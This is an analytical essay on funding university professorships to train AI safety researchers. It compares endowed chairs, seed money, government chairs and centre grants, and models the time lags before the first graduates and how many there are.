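# Funding university professors to increase AI safety talent

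## What it means to fund a safety professor, and why donors do it

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including in the extreme case where people lose control of them. The field is young and small. In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and by 2025 over a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Few of them can have trained in a university safety lab, since hardly any existed. The field developed largely in nonprofits, online forums and AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building a field outside academia, researchers escaped its drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

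Some donors want to bring AI safety into universities by paying for professors. A gift may create a new post or support professors who already hold one, as the 2016 grant behind the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, did. Both are forms of field-building, which means spending to increase the number and skill of people working on a subject rather than paying for the work itself. The two overlap somewhat because professors also do research, but the case for funding a professorship rests mostly on the people the professor trains.

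### The job and the ladder to it

An American research university pays a computer science professor's salary and supplies the building, but the professor has to find most of the other resources. UC San Diego advertised AI posts for people who would build a programme of "high-quality, federally-funded research" and teach undergraduates and graduates. An advertisement on the website of MICDE, a computational research institute at the University of Michigan, lists much the same duties, plus mentoring graduate students and service to the university.

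Grants pay for PhD students' stipends, tuition and computing, so a professor who raises more money can take on more students. The professor chooses students from the applicants, suggests research problems, reviews results about once a week, and judges with a committee whether the thesis is good enough. A professor's service work includes shortlisting candidates for the department's openings and voting with colleagues on hiring and promotion, so one appointment can affect others for decades.

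Becoming a professor takes a long time. A PhD in the United States usually takes five or six years. Some graduates then become postdocs, researchers on fixed-term contracts in someone else's lab, though many in computer science skip this step. The US government table *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, from NCSES, shows that 21.6% of new computer science PhDs in 2024 had a definite postdoc lined up. The next step is a tenure-track post, which starts on a fixed term and becomes permanent if its holder passes a review. Under a 1940 statement by the American Association of University Professors and the Association of American Colleges, this probation should last at most seven years. The review usually takes place in about the sixth year.

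A professor's title often shows whether they have passed the tenure review, but the same title can mean different things at different universities. A 2026 listing, University of Michigan's *Asst Professor*, offers a post in generative AI and cognitive science to either an assistant professor without tenure or an associate professor with it; promotion to full professor comes later. University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, a 2026 vacancy at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, includes research, teaching, examining and admissions duties but runs for a fixed term. A donor who funded a job like that would be paying for a few years of someone's work.

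A donor who funds a tenure-track professorship adds a scarce kind of job. In the NCSES figures, 54.9% of the new computer science PhDs had a definite job, 28% of those jobs were in academia, and 60.7% of the academic jobs were on the tenure track. That means about 9% of the graduates, or some 145 people nationwide, had a tenure-track job, with others to follow after a postdoc. The share of American faculty who are full-time tenured or tenure-track professors also fell from 53% in 1987 to 32% in 2023, according to an AAUP analysis reported by Higher Ed Dive.

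Most of the people a safety professor trains, however, will work outside universities. *Doctoral Programs*, from the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American departments, reports that 61.7% of 2025 US doctoral graduates with a known job went to industry and 32.2% stayed in academia. Whether a donor should count a graduate at an AI company as a success depends on what the graduate does there.

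### The multiplier argument

The usual argument for funding training instead of research is the talent multiplier, the claim that money or time spent bringing in and training others yields more work than the same amount spent directly on research. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the simplest version of this argument. If someone uses a little time they could have spent on direct work to get an equally talented friend to do such work for life, they add a whole career and so multiply their own lifetime effect "by almost a factor of 2".

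Suppose the recruiter has *T* working years left and spends *t* of them recruiting a friend who also has *T* years left. Together they put in 2*T* − *t* years, compared with the *T* years the recruiter would have put in alone, a ratio of 2 − *t*/*T*. If recruiting takes six months of a forty-year career, the ratio is about 1.99.

This argument depends on the recruit being about as able as the recruiter, and on a modest effort being enough to change what people do for a living. Neither premise needs to hold exactly. Let *q* be the recruit's output relative to the recruiter's, and let *p* be the chance that the effort brings in someone who would otherwise have stayed away. Recruiting is the better choice whenever *p* × *q* × *T* is greater than *t*. With the numbers above, *p* × *q* only has to exceed one in eighty. A recruiter who succeeded one time in forty, and whose recruits were half as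 productive, would break even.

That is a very low bar, which helps explain why the argument is popular in the field. It is also a reason to doubt the argument, because the same bar would favour recruiting over direct work in almost any profession, and if everyone recruited, no research would get done. Bergal concedes having no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work and offers intuitions, including the view that many recent hires at safety organisations would do more good by building capacity. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood and whom Bergal interviewed for the piece, thought that the training programme MATS looked at least competitive with Redwood as a way of getting safety research done, but did not know how many of those hires could build capacity.

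Ability is the harder premise to check. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, with the best people considerably more productive than their peers, and reports that some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, of whom only a small fraction have what the employer wants. If that is right, the average recruit may have a *q* close to zero, while one exceptional recruit makes up for many failures. Some critics also think the field has done net harm so far, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. If they are right, funding professors to train more people for similar work would multiply the harm.

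There is at least some data on tractability. In 2023 Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, surveyed people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. Of the 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. Student and other university groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours, by 20%. Bergal cautions that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations it was funding, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had that funder's grantees in mind.

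No doctoral supervisor or computer science lab appears among the influences that at least 2% of respondents named. Two Oxford research institutes appear near the bottom, and the academics higher up, such as the philosophers Peter Singer and Nick Bostrom, are there for their writing. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, started a machine-learning PhD to prepare for safety work, yet credited early contacts, personal grants and MATS when Bergal asked what had mattered most. None of this counts heavily against professors, because the question was about what sets people on a path, and a professor's main contribution is to make them good at the work once they are on it. But the best evidence that recruiting is tractable is therefore not evidence about funding professors.

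80,000 Hours makes another calculation for BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Over 7,000 people have gone through BlueDot, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those people only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would have added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the result scales with it. Field-builders call this kind of effect additionality, meaning how much of what follows a gift would not have happened without it. Both arguments come from the same circle of people, since Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, and Bergal commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours guide.

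### Why a professorship is a special case

A donor who funds a professorship pays for someone whose ordinary duties include recruiting, whereas Bergal's recruiter gave time. The professor trains PhD students in the lab for years, teaches courses that reach many more students who never join it, and slowly changes the norms that the department's hiring committees use to decide whether a safety researcher is a serious candidate. Some donors also hope for prestige, so that AI safety becomes "a respected academic field", in the words of the forum essay *The role of academia in AI Safety*, but of these results donors can count only the trained people.

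Donors are also drawn to how long a professorship lasts. A tenured professor may stay for thirty years, and an endowed chair, a professorship funded by the yearly income from an invested gift, outlives its first holder. 80,000 Hours says an academic can spend most of the working week on research and still teach or train dozens of students. Reaching dozens requires counting students taught as well as doctoral graduates, since the median programme in the CRA survey awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, or 13 to 14 over thirty years at that pace. Donors would do well to take seriously 80,000 Hours' caveat that an academic who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent.

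The multiplier argument needs a professor who has two separate skills, supervising students and judging which safety problems matter. Universities look strong on supervision. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an older forum essay, pointed out that academia has plenty of senior people who can guide juniors, and that the safety community outside it lacked them. A commenter replied that those seniors would not necessarily have anything useful to say about safety, and that most people doing safety research in universities seemed to have advisers who didn't.

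Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, raised the sharpest doubt about tractability in a comment on *The role of academia in AI Safety*. Byrnes saw no special difficulty in funding a project led by a particular professor, which a donor can judge on its merits like any other. But if a donor endowed a chair in AI safety, Byrnes suspected that universities would "happily take the money", spend it on whatever their professors would have done anyway, and mention "AGI safety" in the press release. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) This is a guess with no cases to support it, but the worry is the right one, because a department that relabels existing research has a *p* of nearly zero, however able the professor.

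### Who pays, and why the wait matters

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant-seekers, also lists Longview Philanthropy, which steered about $60 million in 2025; the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with $35 million; and Schmidt Sciences, with $10 million.

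Schmidt Sciences is the funder that concentrates on academic research, and its grants show that university funding often goes to existing faculty. Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions $500,000 from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety research by three current faculty members. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, by contrast, is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

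Donors who fund a new professorship often wait five to ten years for the main benefit, which is the work of people trained because of their gift. The university has to run a search, the new professor has to arrive and admit students, and the students need years to become useful, though some will publish good papers before they graduate. Across American computing departments, changes in enrolment also take years to affect the number of doctorates. In the departments that CRA tracks over time, computer science doctorates reached a record 1,351 in 2025, up by half since 2020, even as new doctoral enrolments fell by 15% in a single year. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* forecasts that this drop will show up in degree counts in the early 2030s.

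How much the lag matters depends on a donor's AI timelines, the probabilities they give for when AI will reach a stated level. That level is usually transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. Many people in the field now expect it to arrive while a new professor's first students would still be in training. If we add a lag of *L* years to the earlier formula, and *T* now stands for the years in which human safety research still makes a difference, the recruit contributes for *T* − *L* years. If *T* is forty, a lag of eight years removes a fifth of the benefit. If *T* is ten, it removes four fifths, and if *T* is seven, the recruit starts too late to contribute.

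A reader of Bergal's post asked whether short timelines weakened the case for field-building. The reply was that people, including some university students, often go from first contact to useful work in less than a year. Another commenter guessed that perhaps half of those starting out in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If short timelines are a concern even with a one-year lag, they are a much greater concern when funding professors, where the lag is five to ten years.

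The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving says their timelines for transformative AI have shortened but remain uncertain. One team there plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, whereas a faculty search commonly takes most of a year. Funding a professorship therefore fits the hedging approach, since it is most useful if transformative AI arrives later.

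Even in those futures, a lot has to go right before the gift produces research. The university has to turn the gift into a post and fill it with someone who would not otherwise have been doing this work there. That person has to attract able students and train them well. Companies will try to hire the graduates, and the professor too. Courses and departmental norms may extend the effect far beyond the lab, or may fade when one enthusiast leaves. Years of delay reduce the value of whatever survives, and the same money could have paid for fellowships, student groups or an existing professor's students.

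## From a gift to a filled post: endowed chairs, centre grants and who decides

Endowing a chair is one of several ways to fund a professor. Seed money pays for the first years of a new tenure-track post, and the university pays after that. A fixed-term centre grant supports a group led by existing professors. Governments also fund chairs, and private donors can sometimes add to that funding.

### Endowed chairs

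The donor and the university sign an agreement that names the chair and states its purpose. The university invests the money and usually spends 4 to 5% of the fund each year, so that the rest can keep up with inflation. The donor normally has no vote on who fills the chair. A committee of professors runs a search, the department votes, and a dean or provost approves the choice. Sometimes the governing board also has to approve it, as with the AI chair described in the University of Washington's *$10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi establishes AI@UW* (2025).

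The price of an endowed chair varies a great deal. The University of Florida (2026) set up a chair in constitutional law for $1 million. Michigan State University's *Broad College gifted $1M for endowed professorship in responsible artificial intelligence* reports the same amount for a post in its business school, and Tulane University's *$2 Million Gift to Establish Faculty Chair in AI* reports a little over $2 million. At Carnegie Mellon, which has one of the top computer science schools, the software company Cadence and its chief executive each gave $3 million (Carnegie Mellon University, *Two Endowed Professorships Created to Support Carnegie Mellon Computer Science*, 2019).

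None of these sums would pay for a computer science professor at a large research university. At 4 to 5%, $1 million yields $40,000 to $50,000 a year and $3 million yields $120,000 to $150,000. UC San Diego offered salaries of $146,000 to $265,000 for its AI posts. If benefits add 30% (an assumption), the lowest salary costs about $190,000 a year, which would require an endowment of $3.8 million to $4.75 million. Many endowed chairs therefore provide a title and a research allowance to someone whose salary the university pays from other money.

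Cropp (2026), in *New professorship to fuel research at the intersection of finance and AI*, reports that an alumnus promised Penn State's business school $3 million from his estate, plus $250,000 over five years so that the college could name someone to the professorship straight away. The $250,000 comes to $50,000 a year, which is too little to hire anyone, and the college gave the title to an associate professor of finance.

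Georgetown's Bertrand Chair is much larger. The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, reports that the gift was $13.7 million, one of the largest the computer science department has ever received. A 4% payout yields $548,000 a year and a 5% payout $685,000. Assuming the professor earns $200,000 and costs $260,000 with benefits, that leaves $288,000 to $425,000 a year for research. Assuming also that a PhD student costs $100,000 a year in stipend, tuition and computing, the chair supports a professor and about three or four students indefinitely. If Georgetown pays the professor from its ordinary budget, the same income supports five to seven students.

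### The same money as a five-year grant

A donor could instead give the $13.7 million to a group of sitting professors and let them spend all of it. An endowment of *G* dollars with a payout rate *r* provides *rG* a year, while a grant spent over *n* years provides *G*/*n* a year, which is 1/(*rn*) times as much. Over five years, the group would have $2.74 million a year, between four and five times the endowment's annual payout.

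This would employ about 13 to 17 research scientists at the $124,200 to $156,000 that the Center for Human-Compatible AI offered in UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026), with benefits at 30% of salary. It could instead support 27 PhD students at a time, under professors whose salaries the university already pays. The table adds up the student-years, using constant dollars and treating the chair as filled from the first day.

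| Years after the gift | Five-year grant | Chair, university pays the salary | Chair, gift pays the salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 137 | 27 to 34 | 14 to 21 |
| 10 | 137 | 55 to 69 | 29 to 43 |
| 25 | 137 | 137 to 171 | 72 to 106 |
| 50 | 137 | 274 to 343 | 144 to 213 |

The chair catches up with the grant after 20 to 25 years if the university pays the salary, and after 32 to 48 years if the gift pays it. This comparison slightly undervalues the chair because it leaves out the professor's own research, teaching and votes on hiring. It also assumes that the university has enough professors who want to supervise 27 safety students. A five-year grant covers roughly one cohort of PhD students, all of whom would have to start at once. But a donor who expects human research to matter for only another 10 or 15 years would need a strong reason to prefer the endowment.

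Centre grants are also quicker, because nobody has to run a faculty search. The donor chooses the person by choosing which group to fund, as Open Philanthropy did with Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley in 2016. These grants have no minimum size, and Schmidt Sciences spent $500,000 on three professors at Ohio State. The proposal fixes the topic only while the money lasts. After that, the professors usually still have their jobs, but nothing commits them to the topic.

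The researchers whom professors hire usually don't have permanent posts. The University of Oxford's *Senior Researcher in Interpretability and AI Safety* (2026) offers £49,119 to £58,265 for work on AI systems that keep learning after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative funds the contract, which runs for one year with a possible second.

Some large gifts to safety research don't pay for any jobs. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power over five years for AI safety research in the UK (Carrillo, 2026, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*). That could be very useful to a professor who has students but not enough chips, though the professor would still need other funding to pay the students.

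### Seed money and government chairs

With seed money, the donor pays for the first few years of a new post and the university promises to pay from then on. Five years of the $190,000 salary costs $950,000, plus whatever the university spends on setting up the lab. The $950,000 is a fifth to a quarter of the endowment needed to pay the same salary forever (the fraction is *rn*, the reciprocal of the formula above). If the university keeps its promise, the donor will have funded five years of a thirty-year career and the university the rest.

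British universities have a version of this called a proleptic lectureship, in which someone starts as a research fellow and later moves into a permanent lectureship. The University of York advertised one in *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2025), at £45,413 to £55,755 a year, and a job-board copy of the advertisement describes the initial fellowship. This is attractive to a donor because three years of that salary comes to between £136,000 and £167,000 before pension and overheads.

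The search takes as long as for any other permanent job, and the department chooses whom to hire. Once the university takes over the salary, the donor has no control over the topic, and if the first holder leaves, the department can advertise the vacancy in any field. The gift may also fund a post the university would have created anyway, because a university will only promise to take over a post it expects to want in five years.

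Canada's federal government began paying for AI chairs after 2017, when it put C$125 million into a national AI strategy and asked CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to run it. Institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto nominate researchers, who hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs for renewable five-year terms while working at a university. Appointing a sitting professor requires no faculty search, but recruiting someone from abroad does. The chairs cover AI in general. Renewal lets the funder review what the holder has worked on, which an endowed chair rarely allows. Private donors have no say in who gets a chair, but they can fund more students in the lab of a chairholder who already works on safety.

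### What the newer AI gifts pay for

Universities have announced several endowed AI posts since 2025, but judging by their published descriptions, none of the four best known is a safety chair. Georgetown wants its Bertrand professor to work at the intersection of technology and ethics. Lisa Singh, who chairs the department, told The Hoya that recent advances had highlighted some of AI's harms, and that she hoped for someone who would also develop AI tools "to improve people's lives". The job could go to a safety researcher or to someone who builds medical software.

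The University of Toronto named its AI chair after Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who has spent recent years warning about AI. Google gave $10 million and the university matched it, according to the university's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*; BetaKit's *University of Toronto establishes AI research chair* specifies Canadian dollars. The money is part endowment and part extra research funding. It is meant to support "curiosity-driven work in artificial intelligence", and the university also hopes for a new wave of AI start-ups. A donor who shares Hinton's worries might well see that as counterproductive.

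Oxford's chair is in the foundations of AI. The university's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* does not give the size of the gift, but Oxford's Endowment Challenge Fund matched it, and together they pay for the post permanently. Oxford filled the post immediately by appointing Michael Wooldridge, who was already in its computer science department.

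The closest of the four to safety is at Harvey Mudd, a small science and engineering college in California. *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship* describes a plan for students to build AI systems and evaluate them for robustness, reliability and energy efficiency. But the post is in "human-centered AI", and the college's *Segal Endowed Professorship in AI* (2026) invites scholars from any discipline, including the arts. The students are also undergraduates, so the professor would have no doctoral students and could only send people on to other universities' labs.

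Harvey Mudd's timetable is a fair guide to how long an outside search takes. The college announced the gift in March 2026, advertised the job on 4 August and asked for applications by 22 September. If all goes well, the professor will start on 1 July 2027, about sixteen months after the announcement. The selection itself can go faster. According to *King's AI Professorships*, King's College London closed applications for its general AI posts on 30 January 2026 and planned final interviews for March and May. Writing the job description beforehand and waiting for the new professor to leave an old job take longer. UC San Diego opened its search in December 2025, first reviewed applications in February and would accept more until the end of August if the posts were still unfilled.

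In September 2026, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin gave Carnegie Mellon a far larger sum, $3 billion. Higher Ed Dive (2026) reports that $2 billion is for a new campus in Miami with nearly 300 faculty, and that $500 million is for the computer science school in Pittsburgh, which will take Griffin's name. The university can use the other $500 million flexibly. Altoona Mirror's *Hedge fund CEO gives $3B to Carnegie Mellon* (2026) reports the same split. According to the summary of Carnegie Mellon University's *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (2026), the computer science money is meant to create "a global powerhouse shaping students, research and technologies". That could mean professors, scholarships or buildings, and the summary does not mention safety.

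At 4 to 5% a year, $500 million would yield $20 million to $25 million, enough for 77 to 96 professors at $260,000 each. By comparison, one safety chair is unlikely to change a top department's priorities, though it may do more at a smaller department.

### Jobs advertised as AI safety

Recent job advertisements suggest that a donor would not solve this just by writing "AI safety" into the agreement.

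In June 2026, the University of York again advertised a permanent post under that name, *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2026). The post is in a group that has worked for nearly four decades on safety assurance, which means building the evidence that a complex system, such as an aircraft engine or a car, is safe to use. York asks for knowledge of software safety analysis as well as AI. This is serious work, and York's engineers were using the word "safety" long before losing control of AI became a common worry. But a donor with that worry could fund such a post and be disappointed, even if the university followed the agreement exactly.

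In US job advertisements, "AI safety" tends to appear in a list of topics. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* has a heading for "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" that includes bot detection and the integrity of online platforms. UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* is closer to AI safety because it lists interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and controllability, but it also lists new computing architectures, so the department could hire a chip designer.

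In this handful of advertisements, the jobs most closely tied to preventing loss of control are the one-year research contracts at Oxford and Berkeley. The advertisements for permanent posts use "safety" more broadly or list it as one option among many. This gives some support to the donors' view that permanent safety posts are scarce, though universities also hire safety researchers through advertisements that don't mention safety.

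Conversely, a chair whose title doesn't mention AI safety can go to an expert in it. Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute gave five-year chairs in "Technology and Society" to Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, whom the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* describes as experts in AI safety. The title doesn't require them to work on AI safety, so the chairs' connection to the field comes from the choice of holders.

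### Would the university have done it anyway?

In a March 2022 comment on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Steven Byrnes similarly warned that universities would relabel existing work. He gave Jacob Steinhardt and Stuart Russell of Berkeley as examples of professors whose projects a donor could compare with work outside universities.

A department can relabel a planned post as a safety chair without acting in bad faith. Suppose it already plans to hire a machine-learning professor at a cost of $260,000 a year, and a donor offers to endow the post as a safety chair. The department accepts and hires the person it had in mind, who does some work on robustness. It then spends the freed $260,000 on a database professor. Everyone has kept to the agreement, but the gift has in effect paid for the database professor.

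A new chair need not bring in a new professor, and many new AI or computing chairs have gone to people already on the staff. Washington's $10 million gift created a chair for Noah Smith, who was already the Amazon Professor of Machine Learning there. Wooldridge was already at Oxford. Carnegie Mellon University gave donor-funded chairs to four of its computer science professors, including Keenan Crane, who had joined in 2015. None of these were safety chairs, so the universities broke no promise about safety.

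These cases probably overstate how often chairs go to sitting professors, because a university can only name a holder on the day of the announcement if that person is already there. Searches like Harvey Mudd's end a year or more later, with less publicity. A chair may also keep a professor who would otherwise have left for a company, and Toronto lists retention among its aims. Giving a safety chair to a sitting professor is exactly what a donor should want if the professor changes subject because of it. Byrnes argued later in the thread that universities already have talent and resources, and that the task is to coax them towards the problem. A $50,000 allowance would be a bargain if it moved an established lab into safety research, but would only add to the professor's CV if the lab carried on as before.

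Backing a named professor does not remove the risk entirely. If a donor pays for two students whom the professor would have supported from a federal grant, the professor can spend the grant on two students working on another topic. But the donor can check the professor's publications and the students' thesis topics, and can stop paying after three or five years. A donor who endows a chair hands over the money before the university begins its first search for someone to fill it.

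Byrnes and the essay's author, who posts as PabloAMC, ended up agreeing that each project should go wherever suits it best, so the case for chairs depends on how universities handle gifts. Donors can write a topic into a chair's title, and universities seem to keep to it. In 2016 the law firm K&L Gates gave Carnegie Mellon $10 million for an endowment in ethics and computational technologies. Seven years later the university honoured two professors with that phrase in their titles, one in the humanities college and one in computer science. The title had kept the money on its broad subject, though it was wide enough to cover two quite different fields.

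A tighter agreement could define safety research in a paragraph, require an outside hire, and state that the post is additional to those the department already planned. The last condition matters most and is the hardest to check, because only the department knows its plans, and they change. Enforcement is also weak, because in much of the United States the state attorney general, not the donor, has the right to enforce a completed gift unless the agreement says otherwise. A donor gains more leverage by paying in yearly instalments than by hiring a good lawyer.

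Toronto and Oxford both put in matching funds, which is a good sign of their commitment. But a university that will spend C$10 million of its own money on an AI chair already wanted one, so a match also suggests to a safety donor that the gift may not have been necessary.

Search committees make it harder for a dean to give the chair to a favourite, because outside candidates compete for it and the faculty votes. They do little to stop the chair's topic from drifting away from AI safety. Committee members judge candidates by the standards of their own fields, so a department with no safety researchers will often prefer the applicant whose work looks most familiar. If the donor chooses a department that already has a respected safety professor, someone there can tell whether a candidate's work is really about safety.

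Hiring several people at once, known as a cluster hire, deals with this more directly, because a university would struggle to fill five new posts from its existing staff, and the new professors can support one another in later votes. The Duke Chronicle (2024) reported a $30 million award from The Duke Endowment for computing, with the first hires going to computer science and to electrical and computer engineering. *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery* (2026) sets a goal of five professors at Tufts University, spread across arts and sciences, engineering, nutrition and international affairs. With so few in each school, they are unlikely to have a majority on any hiring committee. Tufts is counting on the gift to inspire other donors to pay for some of the five, and the institute's director is to work with the provost, the deans and faculty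 leaders.

Academic freedom limits all of these safeguards. The 1940 statement on tenure also entitles professors to full freedom in research and publication. A university can advertise for and hire a safety researcher, but it can't stop that person from switching to another topic after tenure, and a donor who tried would put off the best candidates. Some of that freedom benefits the donor, because a chair tied to the safety problems of 2016 would be of little use now.

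A charity could pick and pay a researcher itself, rather than leave the choice to the university, and ask a department to host them. The department could veto the charity's choice. Relabelling would be almost impossible under this arrangement. But the researcher would teach no courses and probably have no vote on hiring, and teaching and voting on hiring are much of the reason to fund a professor.

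## How one professorship produces researchers, year by year

Suppose a university receives a gift in year 1 and, as agreed, hires someone from outside the university to do AI safety research. The search takes most of that year and the professor arrives in year 2, as Harvey Mudd hopes its new professor will. If the search fails, the department usually waits for the next hiring season, which delays every later step by a year.

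### The calendar

A new professor can start working with undergraduates, summer interns and postdocs almost immediately, because none of them go through doctoral admissions. PhD students take longer to recruit, because American departments mostly choose them in winter for the following autumn. A professor who accepts the job in spring may have missed the main round, and can either take on students the department has already admitted or wait until year 3. The calculations below assume that the first PhD students start in year 2, which is slightly optimistic.

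Students who start in year 2 might publish their first papers in year 3 or 4, allowing for courses and peer review. A paper takes months or a year, according to *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a forum essay by an AI safety researcher who quit a German doctoral programme.

Students who start in year 2 graduate in year 8 if their PhDs take six years. People who received American computer science doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The median from the start of graduate school, which can include an earlier master's degree, was 6.8 years. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) similarly estimates that extra students admitted in 2024 would graduate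 around 2029 or 2030.

If the donor has funded a post for someone without tenure, the tenure review comes at about the time the first students graduate. A professor who failed it would leave, and the rest of the lab would need new supervisors.

In the NCSES figures cited earlier, about 9% of new computer science PhDs have a tenure-track job lined up and another 21.6% have a postdoc. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) cites research finding that about 33% of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering get a tenure-track post within five or six years of their PhD. So the lab's first new professor could start between year 8 and year 14, and would need another six years to produce a PhD graduate.

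| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The university signs the agreement and runs the search |
| 2 | The professor arrives and takes on interns, undergraduates and the first PhD students |
| 3 to 4 | The first students publish |
| 8 | The first PhD students graduate |
| 8 to 14 | One of those graduates may become a professor |
| 14 to 20 | That new professor's first PhD students graduate |

### Counting the graduates

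A few symbols are enough to turn this calendar into numbers. Let *a* be the year in which the professor arrives, *m* the number of PhD students admitted each year, and *d* the length of a PhD in years. Everyone admitted finishes, or, more realistically, *m* counts only those who will. The number of students who have graduated by the end of year *Y* is then

*N*(*Y*) = *m* × (*Y* − *a* − *d* + 1)

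from year *a* + *d* onwards, and zero before that. The 1 is there because the first group graduates in year *a* + *d* itself.

A professor who arrives in year 2, admits 1.5 students a year (three every two years) and trains each for six years would produce the first 1.5 graduates in year 8. The total would reach 4.5 graduates by the end of year 10, when three groups have finished, and 19.5 by the end of year 20, when thirteen have.

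Not all of them will work on safety after graduating. If a share *s* do, the professor has added *s* × *N*(*Y*) safety researchers. With *s* at 50%, that is 2.25 people after ten years and 9.75 after twenty. The table varies *s* and one other assumption at a time.

| Case | First graduates | Graduates by end of year 10 | Graduates by end of year 20 | In safety by year 20 if 25%, 50% or 75% stay |
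|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 students a year, six-year PhD | Year 8 | 4.5 | 19.5 | 4.9, 9.8 or 14.6 |
| First students start in year 3 | Year 9 | 3 | 18 | 4.5, 9 or 13.5 |
| Four-year PhD | Year 6 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 5.6, 11.3 or 16.9 |
| 0.45 students a year | Year 8 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 1.5, 2.9 or 4.4 |

The length of the PhD matters a lot in the first decade and fairly little after that. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives a range of three to seven years, depending on the country. A donor who wants researchers soon therefore has some reason to prefer Britain, where four years is common, to the United States. However, American students often use the extra time to learn what British students would have learned in a master's degree.

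Student intake matters more. The last row uses the median rate per tenure-track professor from the CRA survey. That rate includes professors who have stopped taking students, so an active AI lab should exceed it. But 1.5 students a year is more than three times the median and implies a lab of nine PhD students at once, which would cost $900,000 a year at the $100,000 per student assumed earlier.

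Georgetown's Bertrand Chair would support three or four students if it also paid the professor's salary. The professor could then take on 0.5 to 0.67 new students a year, and roughly seven to nine would graduate by year 20. The professor would have to win other grants to reach 19.5 graduates. If those grants would otherwise have gone to another safety lab, the students they fund shouldn't be counted as a result of the gift.

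Finding applicants is easier. The National Academies committee concluded that American computing programmes had enough qualified applicants and would admit more if they had the money and faculty to train them. In the CRA survey, departments reported 47,267 doctoral applications for 2025 and 5,955 offers, about one for every eight applications. Many people will have applied to several departments, but a new professor with money for students probably still adds places rather than competing for a fixed pool of students. This is less certain at less prestigious universities, because many students apply only to the top programmes and the committee thought that lower-ranked departments might have unused capacity.

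Nobody has measured *s* across university safety labs, so the 50% is a guess to check against the placements of particular groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. General job figures don't help much. Industry's share of new US computing PhDs in the departments that CRA tracks fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025, but such swings don't necessarily change how many of a lab's graduates work on safety.

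Visas could lower *s*. In 2024, 57.8% of computer science doctorate recipients held temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The National Academies committee warned that work-visa rules are manageable for large companies but can be prohibitive for start-ups and small firms. Many safety organisations are small, so some graduates who want to join one may end up at a large technology company instead.

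A donor should also subtract the graduates who would have worked on safety without this professor. If half of the graduates stay in the field, but a fifth of all graduates would have entered it through another lab or a fellowship, the professor has added 30% of 19.5, or about six people by year 20, rather than ten. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out an effect in the other direction. A student who cares about safety may take a doctoral place from someone who doesn't, whereas a safety organisation would have filled its vacancy with another safety researcher.

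### Research before anyone graduates

The model so far makes the first seven years look unproductive, which is misleading because PhD students spend most of their time on research. We can count years of work instead of people. Each student contributes up to six years before graduating, and half of the graduates then keep working on safety. The table keeps the original case of 1.5 students a year and assumes that all students work on safety while in the lab.

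| End of year | Total years of work by PhD students | Total years of work by graduates who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 94.5 | 21 |
| 20 | 139.5 | 58.5 |
| 30 | 229.5 | 189.8 |

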